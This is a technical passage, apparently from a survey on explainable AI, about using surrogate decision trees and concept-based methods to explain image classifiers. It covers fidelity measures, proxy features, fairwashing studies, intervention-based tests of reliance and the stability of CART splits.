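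ProtoTree, which Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, introduced, needs no annotated features. It is a decision tree built into a neural network, and each node holds a prototype, a list of numbers that represents a small part of a picture. The network computes a similar list for every position in a photograph, and the node compares its prototype with the closest one. If the distance between them is d, the photograph goes right with weight

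p = exp(−d)

and left with weight 1 − p. A perfect match therefore sends it entirely to the right, while a distance of 1 sends only 37% of it there. Splitting photographs in this way lets the network learn the prototypes and its other weights together. After training, Nauta and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph, so that people can look at it. They also remove branches whose leaves hardly favour any class, and they let each photograph follow a single path.

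For the birds, this left about 200 prototypes, and the tree compares a photograph with eight of them on average. For example, it classifies a bird with a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye as a scarlet tanager. One tree was right 82.2% of the time, while the less interpretable networks scored between 85.8% and 87.5%. Five trees voting reached 87.2%, but that gives a reader about 1,000 prototypes to study.

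ProtoTree's splits are what the classifier computes, so fidelity is not an issue. But the prototypes have no names, so the viewer has to guess what a patch with a red chest stands for, as with the groups of patches that ACE finds.

### Explaining a classifier already in use

An auditor usually has to examine a classifier that somebody else built and that is already in use. A bottleneck model or a ProtoTree trained on the same photographs would be a different classifier with different mistakes, so examining it would not show why the existing one failed. Rudin disputes what ProPublica's journalists concluded from their surrogate of COMPAS, for example, but they had no access to the model itself because it is a trade secret.

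Rudin herself gives an example in which an imperfect explanation would have been enough to reveal a problem. A network that analysed x-rays was using the word "portable", which appears in the image to indicate the type of machine. She writes that this could not have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even with an explained one. If a tree agrees with the classifier on 80% of images and splits on "printed text", an auditor can test whether the classifier relies on printed text, even though the two disagree on the other 20%.

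How much a surrogate leaves unexplained matters more when an auditor wants to rule out a bias than when they want to find one. If the tree never splits on skin colour but its predictions differ from the classifier's on a fifth of the images, the classifier may still be using skin colour on those images.

Rudin's proposals for regulation would give auditors another option. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A less strict proposal would make companies report how accurate an interpretable model would be. The ban would apply to the x-ray network, given the figures above, but not clearly to the bird classifiers, whose interpretable versions are slightly less accurate.

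### How much attributes explained in ELUDE

How serious these objections are depends on how much of a classifier's behaviour annotated features can explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured this with ELUDE. They recorded the classes that their scene network, trained on Places365, predicted for annotated photographs from ADE20K. They used 11,839 photographs for fitting, 3,947 for choosing settings and another 3,947 for testing.

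Ramaswamy and colleagues used a linear model as the surrogate instead of a tree. The model has one weight per attribute for each class, adds up the weights of the attributes present, and predicts the class with the highest total. A penalty on the size of the weights sets most of them to zero. The share of the classifier "explained" is the surrogate's fidelity on the test photographs. They grouped the 365 scenes first into two classes and then into sixteen to see how complexity affects fidelity.

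| Task | Attributes used, out of 112 | Explained by attributes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 6 | 95.7% | 97.7% |
| Sixteen scene groups | 29 | 46.2% | 78.0% |

For indoor and outdoor scenes, the six weights are +2.14 for sky, +1.44 for tree, +0.87 for building, −1.59 for floor, −1.32 for wall and −0.61 for ceiling. A positive total points to "outdoor". Without the model's constant term, a room with a window onto the sky totals 2.14 − 1.59 − 1.32 − 0.61 = −1.38, so the model correctly returns "indoor".

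With sixteen groups, the attributes recovered 99.0% of the network's "home/hotel" predictions and 93.5% of those for commercial buildings and towns, but only 14.2% for workplaces and 6.5% for cultural and historical places. They recovered none for seven groups, including indoor transport, industrial sites, and mountains and deserts. The average over the sixteen groups is 21%, compared with 6% for a model that always gives the same answer.

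Missing attributes are only part of the reason. "Mountain" is among the annotated attributes and has one of the largest weights for the group of mountains, deserts and sky, yet the surrogate never predicted that group for photographs the network had assigned to it. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that ADE20K contains many more homes and hotels than other scenes, so errors on small groups have little effect on the fit. The strong penalty used for this task may have made this worse. The 46.2% therefore reflects the fitting method as well as the vocabulary.

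Ramaswamy and colleagues used a longer list of 660 attributes for all 365 scenes. The network predicted 121 of these scenes more than 25 times each. For 46 of those 121, including berths and arcades, the attributes never reproduced the network's prediction. They reproduced more than 80% of the predictions for only eight scenes, such as bedrooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets. Most of these eight have a typical object that someone had annotated.

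### The residual

To capture what the attributes miss, ELUDE adds a second part that uses the activations f(x) from the layer just before the network's output. The complete explanation gives the classes the scores

Wᵀ A(x) + Vᵀ U f(x)

where A(x) lists the attributes of photograph x and W their weights. U reduces the several hundred activations to a small number r of weighted sums, and V gives each sum a weight for every class. If both parts were fitted together, the second could simply copy the network's output layer and make the attributes unnecessary. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore fit W first, keep it fixed, and only then fit U and V.

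For the sixteen groups, four sums raised the explained share from 46.2% to over 70%, and eight raised it to over 75%, close to the ceiling. For the 365 scenes, it took 32 sums to reach 65% and 64 to reach 70%. To find out what the sums stand for, Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the photographs where each was highest and lowest. One sum seemed to respond to castle-like buildings, and others to people eating, golf courses and shop windows. Annotating such features and adding them to the list would shrink the residual.

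The residual can capture unannotated features, but it also corrects mistakes in the first fit. If the attribute part never returns the group with the mountains, the residual can reduce the error by responding to mountains, even though people had annotated them. In a test with bird species, several directions in the residual each corresponded to a single species that the attributes had never recovered, such as the rock wren. Such a direction improves fidelity but does not explain how the network recognises the species.

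Although the residual has only eight sums, each one combines many activations and can take any value, so it can convey far more than a yes/no attribute. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn against citing a small residual as proof that a network is interpretable enough.

In the bird test, human annotations explained only 29.4% of the predictions of one of Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models, even though its output depends only on 112 units trained to represent the annotated attributes. The figure for an ordinary network was 26.6%, and with about 1,160 test photographs, the difference could be chance. For a typical species, only two of the ten attributes with the most weight in the surrogate were also among the bottleneck model's top ten. Ramaswamy and colleagues believe that the units' exact values carry extra information that yes-or-no annotations don't capture.

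The quality of the annotations probably matters too. Kazhdan and colleagues identified 96% of the birds from the cleaned labels alone. A surrogate that accurate would have matched the bottleneck model far more than 29.4% of the time, which suggests that Ramaswamy and colleagues used the original, noisier annotations of each photograph. If so, annotation error accounts for some of what the surrogate seems to leave unexplained.

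Designers of bottleneck models have the same problem with incomplete feature lists, and some now build in a residual. But a user may correct "blue wing" to "grey wing" while the residual still contains traces of blue. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses this with a model that learns how the features and the residual vary together. When a user corrects a feature, the model adjusts the residual to fit the new value.

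### What a tree could add

Ramaswamy and colleagues chose a linear model because they consider it easy to understand. It is also convenient for the residual, because the scores of two linear models can be added. They further assume that the network's activations represent the attributes linearly.

In a linear model, an attribute changes the score by the same amount in every photograph. A bed, for instance, raises the "home/hotel" score just as much when it is beside medical equipment that suggests a hospital ward. A tree can split on the equipment first and treat the bed differently in each branch, so it might have recovered some of the missing groups, especially with class weights to make up for their small size.

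But CART needs many splits to represent rules that count features, and the rule for indoor and outdoor scenes is a weighted vote of six attributes. No one seems to have fitted both kinds of surrogate to the same scene network, so it is unknown which effect would be larger.

Neither model can recover what nobody annotated. As in the ambulance example, the best that any surrogate can do is return the most common predicted class for each combination of answers. In general, the highest possible agreement is

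F* = (1/N) × Σₐ maxₖ n(a, k)

where n(a, k) is the number of images with the combination of answers a and the predicted class k, and N is the number of all images.

In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) define a similar limit for concepts found inside a network. Their "model completeness error" is the smallest error that any function of the concepts can have in predicting the network's output. They prove that this error is small if the concepts can reconstruct the network's activations accurately and small changes in the activations have only small effects on the output. This guarantee does not cover annotated features, because people choose them for their meaning rather than to reconstruct activations.

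With 112 attributes, F* is of little practical use. Most photographs have a combination of answers that no other photograph shares, so the formula gives almost 100% for any sample, regardless of how well the attributes predict the classifier's output. A more useful estimate is the agreement on held-out images of a flexible model, such as a large forest of trees, fitted to the same table. If the forest does much better than the small tree, the tree is too simple. If the forest also does badly, the annotations are probably incomplete or wrong, or there are too few images.

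### Judging a fidelity figure

A figure such as 46.2% means little without a lower and an upper point of comparison. The simplest lower baseline is the share of the most common predicted class. If that class is "home/hotel" for the sixteen groups, its share can be at most 46.7%, because the surrogate recovered 99% of that group and a larger share would have put its overall score above 46.2%. The real share must be somewhat lower, because the surrogate also recovered predictions from eight other groups. Always answering "home/hotel" might still do almost as well as the surrogate does with 29 attributes.

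To get the ceiling in the table, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a new linear layer on the network's own activations, using the same photographs. The ceiling allows for the network being harder to imitate on ADE20K, which differs from the network's training photographs. It is only an estimate, although they call it an upper bound. The network's own output layer reproduces the predictions perfectly from the same activations, so 78.0% is what a linear layer could learn from about 12,000 unevenly distributed photographs.

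*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) calculates a ceiling on how well a sum of separate feature effects can reproduce the output of a model of tabular data, but this ceiling is valid only if the features are independent. On 13 real datasets, 48% of the scores for the methods compared with the ceiling were above it.

With both points of comparison, we can express fidelity as the share of the possible improvement that the surrogate achieved:

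(F − F₀) / (C − F₀)

Here F is the fidelity, F₀ the share of the most common class and C the ceiling. If 30% of the predictions were "home/hotel", the result for sixteen groups would be 16.2/48, or 34%. If F₀ were 40%, the result would be 16%. The result for indoor and outdoor scenes depends much less on F₀. It is 96% if the two classes are equally common and 93% if one class accounts for 70% of the photographs.

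Another measure also accounts for the surrogate's confidence. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses it to compare 210 sets of 50 bird attributes. For each set, a linear classifier predicts the species from the human annotations. The measure divides this classifier's cross-entropy, which is high when it gives the right answer a low probability, by that of a "null" classifier that uses only how common each species is. A result of 0 means the attributes determine the species completely, and 1 means they don't help at all.

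The same ratio can be computed with the predicted class as the target. For the ambulance tree, the class shares in the leaves give a cross-entropy of 0.319, compared with 0.693 for a classifier that gives both classes a probability of one half, so the ratio is 0.46. The tree agrees with the classifier on 87.5% of the images but leaves almost half of the initial uncertainty about the predicted class.

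Finally, an overall figure needs a breakdown by class, because it can hide classes like the seven that the attributes never recovered. Someone who wants to know how the network recognises industrial sites would learn nothing from this surrogate, even if its overall figure were higher.

### When the winning class is not enough

Fidelity usually measures only whether the surrogate returns the same top class as the classifier. Kumar and Ahuja show how much this can miss in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026). They study methods that automatically find concepts in a network's last layer and give each an importance for every class. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), rebuilds a class's score by multiplying each concept's strength by its importance and summing the products. SURF fits no parameters, so the result depends only on what the explanation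 contains.

SURF then compares all the scores, not just the highest. One version averages the errors in the raw scores. Another uses the probabilities:

½ × Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

where pᵢ is the network's probability for class i and p̂ᵢ the surrogate's. The result is the share of probability that the surrogate assigns to the wrong classes, from 0 to 1.

Kumar and Ahuja first tested the measures. They took a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object and used its own output weights as a perfect explanation. Then they replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. A good measure's score should get worse at each step. One older measure still gave 100% agreement after the first step, because it does not use the importances. Another, which trains a small neural network as the surrogate, gave 9% agreement for the perfect explanation and 98% for the completely random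 one. SURF's errors were zero for the perfect explanation and rose at both steps. After the first step, the top class still matched 97.5% of the time, although 86% of the probability was misplaced.

They then compared seven published methods on the same network, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Same top class | Probability in the wrong classes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
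| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |

Four of the methods match the top class almost perfectly but misplace between a fifth and almost two thirds of the probability. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. They suggest that most of the methods learn the concepts for a class only from pictures of that class. The concepts for "piano" then give unreliable scores for a picture of a dog, which often goes unnoticed as long as "dog" still comes first.

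SURF covers only the last layer, and Kumar and Ahuja did not apply it to trees or human annotations. Their criticism of trained surrogates also applies less to a surrogate tree. A neural network that maps concepts to classes can perform computations that the reader never sees, whereas the tree is itself the explanation, and all of its splits are visible. But a tree fitted on predicted classes still has the other weakness, because it ignores how close the other classes came to being predicted. For a regression tree that stores the average probability of each class, the formula above could measure the error.

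The test with random explanations is also easy to adapt. If someone shuffles the annotations so that each image gets another image's answers and then refits the tree, the tree's agreement with the classifier on held-out images should fall to roughly the share of the most common class.

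## Whether a split shows reliance or only correlation

A tree can closely match a classifier's outputs and still split on a feature that the classifier does not use. Suppose a classifier returns "ambulance" if a red cross is visible on a vehicle and "van" otherwise. Half of 1,000 photographs show a cross. The annotators did not record crosses, but they did record flashing lights, which appear in 90% of the photographs with a cross and 10% of those without.

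| Red cross (not annotated) | Flashing light | Images | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 450 | ambulance |
| yes | no | 50 | ambulance |
| no | yes | 50 | van |
| no | no | 450 | van |

CART splits on the light, which lowers the Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0.18. The tree returns "ambulance" if there is a light and "van" if there isn't, and it agrees with the classifier on 900 of the 1,000 photographs. Agreement would be about the same on held-out photographs, because lights and crosses appear together there as well.

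Suppose someone removes the light from all 500 photographs that have one and runs the classifier again. Its predictions don't change, because it relies on the crosses, which are still there. The tree, which splits on the light, now returns "van" for every vehicle, so its agreement with the classifier drops from 90% to 50%.

The light is a proxy feature, meaning that the tree splits on it only because it occurs together with what the classifier uses. Adding a column for crosses would help only if the annotations were accurate. Suppose the annotators overlooked 120 of the 500 crosses because they were small. Splitting on the cross would then reduce impurity by 0.306, compared with 0.32 for the light, so CART would still put the light at the top.

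### Three readings of a split

A reader who sees a split on "flashing light" can draw three conclusions of increasing strength, and each needs its own evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The light predicts the output on images like these | Agreement on held-out images | True |
| The classifier encodes the light | A detector that finds the light in the activations, even where light and cross do not occur together | Unknown |
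| The classifier relies on the light | A change in the output when only the light changes | False |

The classifier could encode the light without relying on it. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, therefore sets two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must become active when the concept is present, and removing or altering the part must change how the concept contributes to the prediction. POEM's attribution conditions cover only the first condition.

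Experiments inside a network can also answer different questions, and *Inference Dynamics* (2026) contrasts two kinds. An interchange intervention copies an internal state from one run of the network into another, for example from a picture with a light into a picture without one, to test whether that state has the causal role researchers suspect. Concept erasure removes the information about an attribute from the activations, and researchers usually then test whether a detector can still recover it. If the detector fails, this shows that the information is gone, but it doesn't show that the network needed it.

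Reliance can also vary from picture to picture. If another classifier predicted "ambulance" whenever a vehicle had a cross or a light, removing the light would change the prediction only if the vehicle had no cross. A test on only one kind of picture could miss this variation.

### Misleading surrogates with high fidelity

Nobody intended to mislead in the red-cross example, but two groups of researchers have shown how easily someone could do so on purpose. Although both groups used tabular data about people, not images, their arguments also apply to a table of annotations.

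Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can use the wrong feature. In their proof, two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The model returns 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation returns 1 if x₁ ≥ 0. Their outputs always match, although the model never uses x₁. The light and the cross are a weaker example, with 90% agreement instead of 100%.

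They then tested how 41 law students reacted to such explanations. Their data described about 32,000 defendants released on bail in US courts, with 37 features each. They used it to build a model that relied on race and gender to predict who would flee or reoffend. The model was a set of nested if-then rules, so they could show some students exactly how it worked. The other students saw one of three explanations, which were also sets of rules. About ten students saw each version, and each student said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

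| What participants saw | Race and gender | Prior jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The fidelity hardly varied, so it can't account for the difference in trust. Trust depended on whether race and gender appeared in the rules. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations were only correlational, but the warning evidently had little effect. With about ten people per group, the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10% and 70% or more is unlikely to be due to chance.

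Lakkaraju and Bastani hid race and gender by excluding them from the explanation and using other features as proxies. A company that chose which image features to annotate could do the same by leaving out skin colour.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, studied a different trick. They define unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often they receive a given outcome. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists, which are decision trees with a single long branch, that minimise

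(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × K

Here K is the number of rules, and β and λ weight unfairness and length. They applied it to random forests trained on two datasets and picked the most faithful list with at most half the model's unfairness. For predicting incomes from US census data, the list had a fidelity of 90.8% and an unfairness of 0.058, compared with 0.13 for the model. For predicting reoffending in Florida, the list's fidelity was only 74.8%, and its unfairness was 0.080, compared with 0.17 for the model.

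This works because the rule list disagrees with the model on some people. A rule list that agreed with the model on everyone would give each group the same outcomes as the model does, and so be just as unfair. For the income model, disagreeing on 9% of people is enough to make the model look fair. Anyone with the model's predictions could measure its unfairness directly, so the rule list can mislead only someone who sees it without the predictions.

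*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) is a larger study, with four tabular datasets and four kinds of model, explained by trees and logistic regressions as well as rule lists. Logistic regressions with less than half the model's unfairness still had fidelity above 81% on the Florida data and above 90% on the other three datasets. Fidelity was about as high for people whose data had not gone into the explanation, and for other models trained on the same task. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that a change in fidelity is not a reliable sign of manipulation, and suggest looking instead at the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. Auditors of an image classifier could similarly check whether a tree without the light, or with another feature at the top, would agree with the classifier almost as often.

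### Removing the feature from the picture

The most direct test of reliance is to erase the feature from the photograph and run the classifier again. This test needs no access to the network's activations. Its main advantage over statistical methods is that everything else in the photograph stays the same, including things nobody annotated.

Erasing a feature leaves a gap in the picture, and the classifier may respond to the gap. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises findings from two methods, ROAR and ROAD. According to the ROAR finding, the classifier's score may fall only because a picture with a gap looks unlike anything in the training data. ROAR therefore retrains the model on pictures with the same kind of gaps, but an auditor would then be testing a new classifier instead of the one in use. According to the ROAD finding, the shape of the gap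 can reveal the class. For example, a grey patch in the shape of a roof light still suggests an ambulance. ROAD fills the gap with plausible values instead of retraining the model.

Russo and colleagues erase named objects from pictures one at a time. To check how much this altered the pictures as a whole, they used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two collections of pictures and is zero if they match. It was 0.76 for Broden and 1.20 for a set of ImageNet pictures, which they consider negligible. They conclude that the classifier's score drops because the objects are missing, not because the edits damaged the pictures. That seems reasonable for crude damage, but an average over a whole collection can't show whether erasing a light also removed the roof bar underneath.

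A control edit is a more specific check. If erasing the light lowers the "ambulance" score by 2 points and erasing an equally large piece of roof lowers it by 1.9, the light itself has little effect.

### Generating pictures that differ in one feature

Image generators can replace a feature with something realistic, or add one that wasn't there. *Explaining in Diffusion* presents DiffEx, a method in which a vision-language model lists features for a subject such as faces or pets. A diffusion model (a program that produces pictures from text) then edits each feature into the same set of photographs, and DiffEx ranks the features by the classifier's average score after the edit.

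Testing every possible feature would take too long, so the search starts with broad groups such as "facial hair", keeps the most influential ones and tries their subtypes. It keeps a subtype only if that subtype has more effect than its group. For example, an age classifier predicted an older age for a face with a "Balbo" beard than with a full beard.

In DiffEx, adding a collar to a pet made a cat-and-dog classifier much more likely to return "dog". This result came from changing the collar itself, whereas the Barlow trees had found only a correlation between dog collars and a network's errors. DiffEx also found combined effects. A hairband and a different lip colour each had little effect on a face's perceived age, but together they made the face seem clearly younger.

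The method's weakness is that an edit may change more than the intended feature. The diffusion model learned from photographs in which features occur together, so a request for grey hair may also produce wrinkles. Fifty people rated from 1 to 5 how well the edits had left everything else unchanged, and the average was only 3.2 for both birds and faces. *Explaining in Diffusion* acknowledges that such side effects could alter the classifier's scores.

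An edit that also changes a correlated feature can bring back the error that the test is meant to catch. Suppose the auditor of the red-cross classifier asks a diffusion model to remove the flashing lights, and in 30% of the photographs with a cross it redraws the vehicle as an ordinary van without the cross. The classifier then changes its output for 135 of the 500 photographs that had a light. The auditor would conclude that the light matters in 27% of cases, when the true figure is zero. This mistake is especially likely with proxy features, because by definition they usually appear with something else.

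### Pictures that separate correlated features

Researchers can test the classifier without editing photographs by using a collection in which the correlation doesn't hold. If lights were equally common with and without crosses, the tree's split on the light would agree with the classifier only half the time.

In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) wrote "cat" or "dog" on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one network on photographs whose caption always matched the animal, and another on photographs captioned with random words.

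Their method divides a network at a hidden layer, copies everything after that layer and retrains the copy to detect a concept, such as the caption "dog". The copy is as powerful as the part of the network it replaces. If even the copy can't detect the concept, they argue, the network can't be using it at that point either. They then run the network and the copy on a sample of unlabelled pictures and look for counterexamples. A concept is "necessary" for a class if no picture gets the class without the concept, and "sufficient" if every picture with the concept gets the class. Two more scores measure whether the concept rules the class out, and whether every picture without the concept gets the class. For "necessary", the score at a given cut-off is

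F1 = 2PR / (P + R), with P = TP / (TP + F) and R = TN / (TN + F)

TP is the number of pictures with both the class and the concept, TN is the number with neither, and F is the number of counterexamples. Averaging over all cut-offs from 0 to 1 gives a score between 0 and 1. A score of about 0.5 means no relationship.

The caption "dog" scored 0.98 as a necessary condition for the class "dog" in the network trained on matching captions, but had no clear relationship to the class in the network trained on random words. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili call these relationships causal, but the scores alone measure only association. In the red-cross example, TP is 450, TN is 450 and F is 50, so P and R are both 0.9. The flashing light would score 0.9 as both a necessary and a sufficient condition for "ambulance", although the classifier ignores it.

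A later experiment is much more convincing. Its sample contained all four combinations of animal and caption, so half of the captions were wrong and the captions no longer depended on the animals. The caption "cat" scored 0.96 for ruling out the class "dog", which is good evidence that the network relied on the text. SECA's planted biases lacked a check of this kind. TCAV, a well-known method that tests whether moving the activations towards a concept would raise the score of a class, failed in the same experiment. It gave a positive result for every picture, which wrongly implied that the caption "cat" made "dog" more likely.

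Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili also fitted decision trees to networks' outputs, using concept detectors as the features. One tree describes how a scene classifier recognises a zen garden, and another how a network grades arthritis in knee x-rays. They used ordinary photographs and x-rays, in which features are naturally correlated, so the trees' splits are no better evidence of reliance than those of any other surrogate tree. The detectors could also be wrong. In an existing set of detectors, the pictures that scored highest for "sheep", "cow" and "elephant" showed dirt fields, such as a horse race track.

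Researchers can easily vary captions independently of animals because they write the captions themselves. To separate lights from crosses, an auditor would have to find enough photographs of unusual vehicles that have one without the other. The auditor can balance the photographs so that the light doesn't correlate with any annotated feature, but can't do the same for a cross that nobody recorded.

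### A CART tree fitted on edits

*BarkXAI* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) combines CART with interventions to explain a network that identifies 21 tree species from photographs of bark, where features such as roughness cover the whole picture. It uses ten operations that change a photograph, including smoothing it, shifting its colours, rotating it and removing the grooves.

For each photograph, the program applies many random combinations of these operations and records the network's confidence in the correct species. The result is a table with one row per combination and one column per operation (1 if applied, 0 if not). CART and a linear model predict the confidence from the columns. A split on "remove grooves" therefore means that confidence changed when the program removed the grooves, not just that it differed between trees with and without them. Because the program picks the operations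 at random, no column can act as a proxy for another. The same design would work for the ambulances, with columns such as "light removed" and "cross covered", and CART would split on the cross.

Removing the grooves and removing the smoother surface between them had the most influence. But both operations delete a large part of the picture, so a strong effect is weak evidence about the grooves in particular. Other operations also have side effects. Rotating a photograph by 30 degrees can leave black corners, and rotating a non-square one by 90 degrees can cut off part of it. The order of the operations also matters somewhat, but the columns don't record it.

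Huang and colleagues evaluated the explanations by comparing them with people's rankings of five properties, such as "smooth" and "furrowed". They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For American beech, the linear model scored 0.86 and the CART tree 0.48, and the linear model did better for nearly all species. This comparison measures whether an explanation seems sensible to people. If a network identified beeches by something no botanist would use, a correct explanation of it should score low. It would have been better to test the explanations on a specially built classifier, using operations whose effect on it was known.

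### Learning a causal graph

Sometimes nobody can edit the images convincingly, as with medical scans. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) proposes a method that needs only the table of annotations and predictions, and applies it to bird photographs and chest x-rays.

The method searches for a causal graph, a diagram with one node per feature and one for the prediction. It starts by connecting every pair of nodes. It then removes a connection if the two are statistically independent, either overall or among images with the same values of some other features. Further rules work out the direction of the remaining connections. The researchers add one fact in advance, which is that the prediction can't cause anything in the picture. Three kinds of connection can then lead from a feature Z to the prediction Ŷ:

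| Connection | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z is a cause of the prediction |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z is not a cause; something unrecorded affects both |
| Z o→ Ŷ | Z is a cause, or something unrecorded affects both, or both |

With only the light and the prediction in the table, the method would return the undecided connection, o→, which shows uncertainty that the tree does not. An additional feature can sometimes resolve this uncertainty. Suppose that annotators also recorded whether it was dark, that lights are easier to spot in the dark, and that crosses are equally visible by day and night. If the light affected the predictions, "ambulance" should be more common in the dark photographs. In this example it is not more common, so the method concludes that the light is not a cause and returns ↔.

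This conclusion depends on the faithfulness assumption, which says that whenever two things appear independent, there is no causal connection between them. The assumption would fail if darkness raised the "ambulance" score by making lights easier to see but lowered it by the same amount in some other way. The tests also need many images, because a weak dependence in a small sample looks like independence.

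Another requirement is that no annotated feature may automatically imply another. SECA's columns don't meet it, since a photograph with "long hair" always has "hair". A feature can also count as a cause here without the classifier relying on it. Suppose vehicles have a roof bar because someone wanted to mount a light, and the classifier responds only to the bar. The graph may correctly list the light as a cause, even though erasing it from a photograph would not change the classifier's output. Sani and colleagues note that simulated interventions may be more informative where they are possible.

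### How well importance scores predict interventions

Recent studies comparing concept explanations with the results of interventions have found only partial agreement. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) removed concepts from pictures and measured how far the concept's importance score and the probability of the class fell. Across the concepts and classifiers, the rank correlation between the two falls was 0.656. Larger falls in importance usually came with larger falls in probability, but there were many exceptions.

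*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, by removing concepts from its internal representation. Removing the ten most influential concepts changed the predicted class for 845 of 5,000 pictures (16.9%), while removing ten random concepts changed it for only 70 (1.4%). The paper takes this difference as evidence that CLIP uses the concepts. But a random concept may be barely present in a given picture, so removing it would do little in any case. A harder comparison would remove ten concepts that are clearly present but ranked low. Also, 83% of the predictions did not change even when all ten top concepts were removed.

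Counting how often the predicted class changes misses smaller effects on the scores. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) measures the margin between the scores of two chosen classes, such as beagle and English foxhound, as it removes concepts in order of rank. It compares this ranking with a random one and with one based on importance for the class as a whole. This measure suits a tree that separates only two classes, like the one for motorbikes and bicycles.

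Interventions on activations have the same problem as detectors, since the direction labelled "light" may represent something else. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* also points out that the intervention and the explanation both depend on the model's parameters. Its method changes the input instead, so researchers can use the same interventions to compare independently trained models.

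### Using the tree to choose what to test

Editing every annotated feature in every photograph would be expensive. A tree reduces the work by suggesting which features to test and in which photographs. For the classifier with the red crosses, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. List the features in the tree and the close competitors that CART rejected at each node. Then look through the photographs on which the tree and the classifier disagree. In the example, these include 50 vehicles that the classifier called ambulances although they have no light. All of them have a red cross, so the auditor would soon add crosses to the list.
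2. Select photographs that reach the split in question. For a split on stripes below "no light", these are vehicles without a light.
3. Remove the feature where it is present and add it where it is absent. Make a control edit of similar size elsewhere in each photograph.
4. Give the edited photographs to annotators who don't know what the test is about, and have them fill in every column again, including the new one for crosses. Discard any photograph in which something other than the intended feature changed.
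5. Run the classifier and compare the changes in class and score with those from the control edits.
6. Repeat the test with pairs of features removed together, in case either one is enough for the classifier.

Covering the cross would change every "ambulance" to "van", and removing the light would change nothing. The number of photographs limits how much a negative result can prove. If none of 60 clean edits changes the prediction, the true rate of changed predictions could still be as high as 5%. The split on the light can stay in the tree because it predicts the output, but the auditor should label it as a proxy for the cross.

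## How much the splits depend on the sample, the annotators and the size of the tree

A tree fitted on a different set of photographs will often split on different features, which matters to an auditor who uses the tree to choose features to test. CART picks the best split at each node without looking ahead and never revises it. If two features are almost equally good, a few images can change which one it picks. A different feature divides the images differently, so CART chooses every split below that node from different groups, and two trees for the same classifier can look unrelated.

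For the 200 ambulances and vans, splitting on the flashing light reduced the impurity by 0.262, and splitting on the roof bar reduced it by 0.247. The two splits divide 196 of the vehicles identically, so the choice between them depends on the four vehicles that have one feature but not the other. The light matches the classifier's output for three of these and the bar for one. A slightly different sample could easily make the roof bar the better split.

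Near-ties between candidate splits are common in photographs because many features, such as handlebars and wheels, occur together. They matter more lower in a tree, where fewer images remain. This is one reason SECA's tree, with 78 features and 300 photographs, was unreliable below its first split.

### How many images make a split reproducible

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, worked out how many examples CART needs before it would probably choose the same split again. The model they explain stays fixed. A program generates new inputs by slightly altering real ones, and the model labels them. At each node, the program compares the best split with every rival. Suppose the best split is ahead of a rival by d, and σ² is the variance that a single example contributes to this difference. In a new sample of n examples, the rival has less than a 5% chance of winning if

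n > 2 × 1.645² × σ² / d²

The factor of 2 is there because both the old and new samples vary. The program adds up the chances for all the rivals and generates more examples until the total is small enough or it reaches a cap. Since d is squared, a lead half as large needs four times as many examples.

For the light and the bar, d is 0.0143 and σ² is about 0.038. With 200 images, the chance that a new sample would put the bar first is about 23%, and lowering it to 5% would take about 1,000 images. (These figures are rough, because the formula assumes a normal distribution and only four images separate the two features.)

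Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on artificial data with five numerical features, then used a program to build 100 five-level trees from it at each of three caps on the number of examples the program could generate per node. The trees all had the same structure only when the cap was a million. They agreed with the forest about 95% of the time on average, and raising the cap hardly changed this, so high fidelity does not show that the splits are reproducible. In a study of a depression questionnaire with 836 patients, the program could generate up to 500,000 artificial patients per split, but the most common tree still appeared in only 86 of 100 runs.

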